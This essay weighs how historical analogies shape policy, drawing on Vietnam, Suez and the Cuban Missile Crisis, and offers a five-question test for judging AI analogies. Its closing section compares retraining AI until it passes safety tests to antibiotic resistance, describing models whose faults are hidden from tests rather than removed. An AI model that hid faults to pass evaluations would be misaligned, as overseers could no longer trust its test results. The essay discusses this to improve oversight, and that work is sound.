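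A human reader, Vivek S, suggested that the history of other technologies is a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it will take over all human thinking work. Electricity and television had no means of taking over that work, and on this question that difference in mechanism matters more than any number of precedents.

"AI is different" is a fair reply to a historical analogy if the person who makes it can say what the difference changes, and applies it to alarming analogies as well as reassuring ones. For example, someone who thinks AI's speed makes the rescue of the ozone layer less reassuring should also accept that developers' ability to inspect AI makes the fate of the Māori less alarming.

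### How governments have used the past

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how American leaders deciding what to do in Vietnam in 1965 thought about the Korean War, the Munich agreement and France's earlier defeat in Vietnam. He argued that these comparisons helped determine which options the leaders took seriously. Korea, for instance, suggested both that intervention could work and that going too far might bring in China. A critic wanted more attention to structure, meaning the circumstances that constrain leaders. Khong replied in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* (2002) that the critic had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain.

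Leaders also use history to defend what they already want to do. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, thinks this has become more common since the attacks of 11 September 2001, but also cites a case from 1956, when the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Eisenhower that Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal resembled Hitler's early moves. Eisenhower did not support the war that followed.

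Such comparisons have a modest effect on the public. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) cites a study in which historical analogies shifted support for a foreign policy by about 7%. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a 2011 experiment in which people read that crime was either a "beast" or a "virus". Both groups preferred tougher policing to measures like those used in public health, but the "virus" group did so by a smaller margin.

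Maas lists 55 analogies for AI and explains how each directs attention to some policies and away from others. If lawmakers think of AI as a product, for example, they may rely on product safety law and overlook dangers that arise while a company is still developing it. He mainly warns that several analogies are always available, and that a bad one can be hard to remove once it is in the law.

The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May did not expect politicians to give up historical analogies, so they tried to improve how politicians use them. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises their advice. Officials should first separate what is known, what is unclear and what they presume. They should then list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs, and keep talking if they have fewer than three points on either side. They should also ask what new evidence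 would change their minds.

Neustadt and May thought President Kennedy's advisers used historical comparisons well during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Comparing the bombing of Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor helped turn Kennedy against a surprise air strike, and the group dropped less useful comparisons with Suez and Berlin. The Carter administration did worse in 1979, when it mistook a Soviet brigade in Cuba for a new provocation. According to The New York Review of Books, nobody had asked when the brigade arrived. It had been there since the 1960s, and the dispute helped defeat an arms treaty.

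### Five questions and a fresh case

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between AI and dangerous germs outweigh the similarities. Germs attack bodies, which have evolved defences, while AI could also disrupt computers, governments and economies. Health authorities have rules for reporting outbreaks, but little comparable exists for AI. A reader called Steve replied that nobody can weigh similarities against differences in general, because the result depends on the purpose of the comparison. For example, he and David, who wrote the essay, are almost identical for a heart surgeon's purposes but may be very different for someone recommending films.

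A test should therefore begin by asking what the comparison is for. It has five questions:

1. What exactly should the comparison show?
2. What caused the outcome in the past case, and does the same cause operate in AI?
3. What are at least three similarities and three differences, and which way does each difference cut?
4. Who picked this case and why, and what happened in others like it?
5. What evidence would make its supporters give it up?

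Miller includes antibiotic resistance as an example of people leaving others to bear the harm they cause. The comparison also suggests that if developers keep retraining an AI until it passes their safety tests, they may be left with the faults that the tests cannot detect.

Antibiotic resistance spreads through selection. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria, while resistant ones survive and multiply. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about this in 1945. A study in *The Lancet* (Murray and colleagues, 2022) estimated that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Retraining an AI can work in a similar way, because a change that hides a fault from the test earns the same reward as a change that removes it. Bacteria fall somewhere between settlers and lead, because they don't plan but do adapt when people try to get rid of them.

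The similarities are that selection happens over and over, that the drug or test is imperfect, and that whoever uses it benefits now while others may pay later. The differences are mixed:

- A developer can scrap a model and start again, but no doctor can recall bacteria that have already spread. This makes AI easier to control, at least before release.
- Bacteria can pass resistance genes to other species. Faults in an AI spread mainly when people copy it or train other systems on what it produces, which people can limit.
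- A hospital laboratory can usually find out within a day or two whether bacteria resist a drug. No equally dependable test shows whether an AI is hiding a fault, which makes AI harder to control.

Someone worried about AI would naturally pick antibiotic resistance as an analogy, and similar cases are easy to find, such as insects that survive insecticides. But vaccines are an exception. The measles vaccine has worked since the 1960s without the virus evolving to escape it. In 2017 the biologists David Kennedy and Andrew Read proposed that vaccines keep working because they act before a germ has multiplied inside the body and prompt the immune system to attack it in several places at once. So repeated selection does not always defeat a defence. For AI, this suggests testing early, using several unrelated methods, and keeping some tests out of training, much as doctors hold some antibiotics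 in reserve.

Researchers could answer the last question by taking models with a known fault, retraining them until they pass one test, and then examining them with a method not used in the training. If the fault was usually gone, the comparison with bacteria would be much weaker. If it was usually still there, developers would have direct evidence of the danger and would no longer need the comparison.
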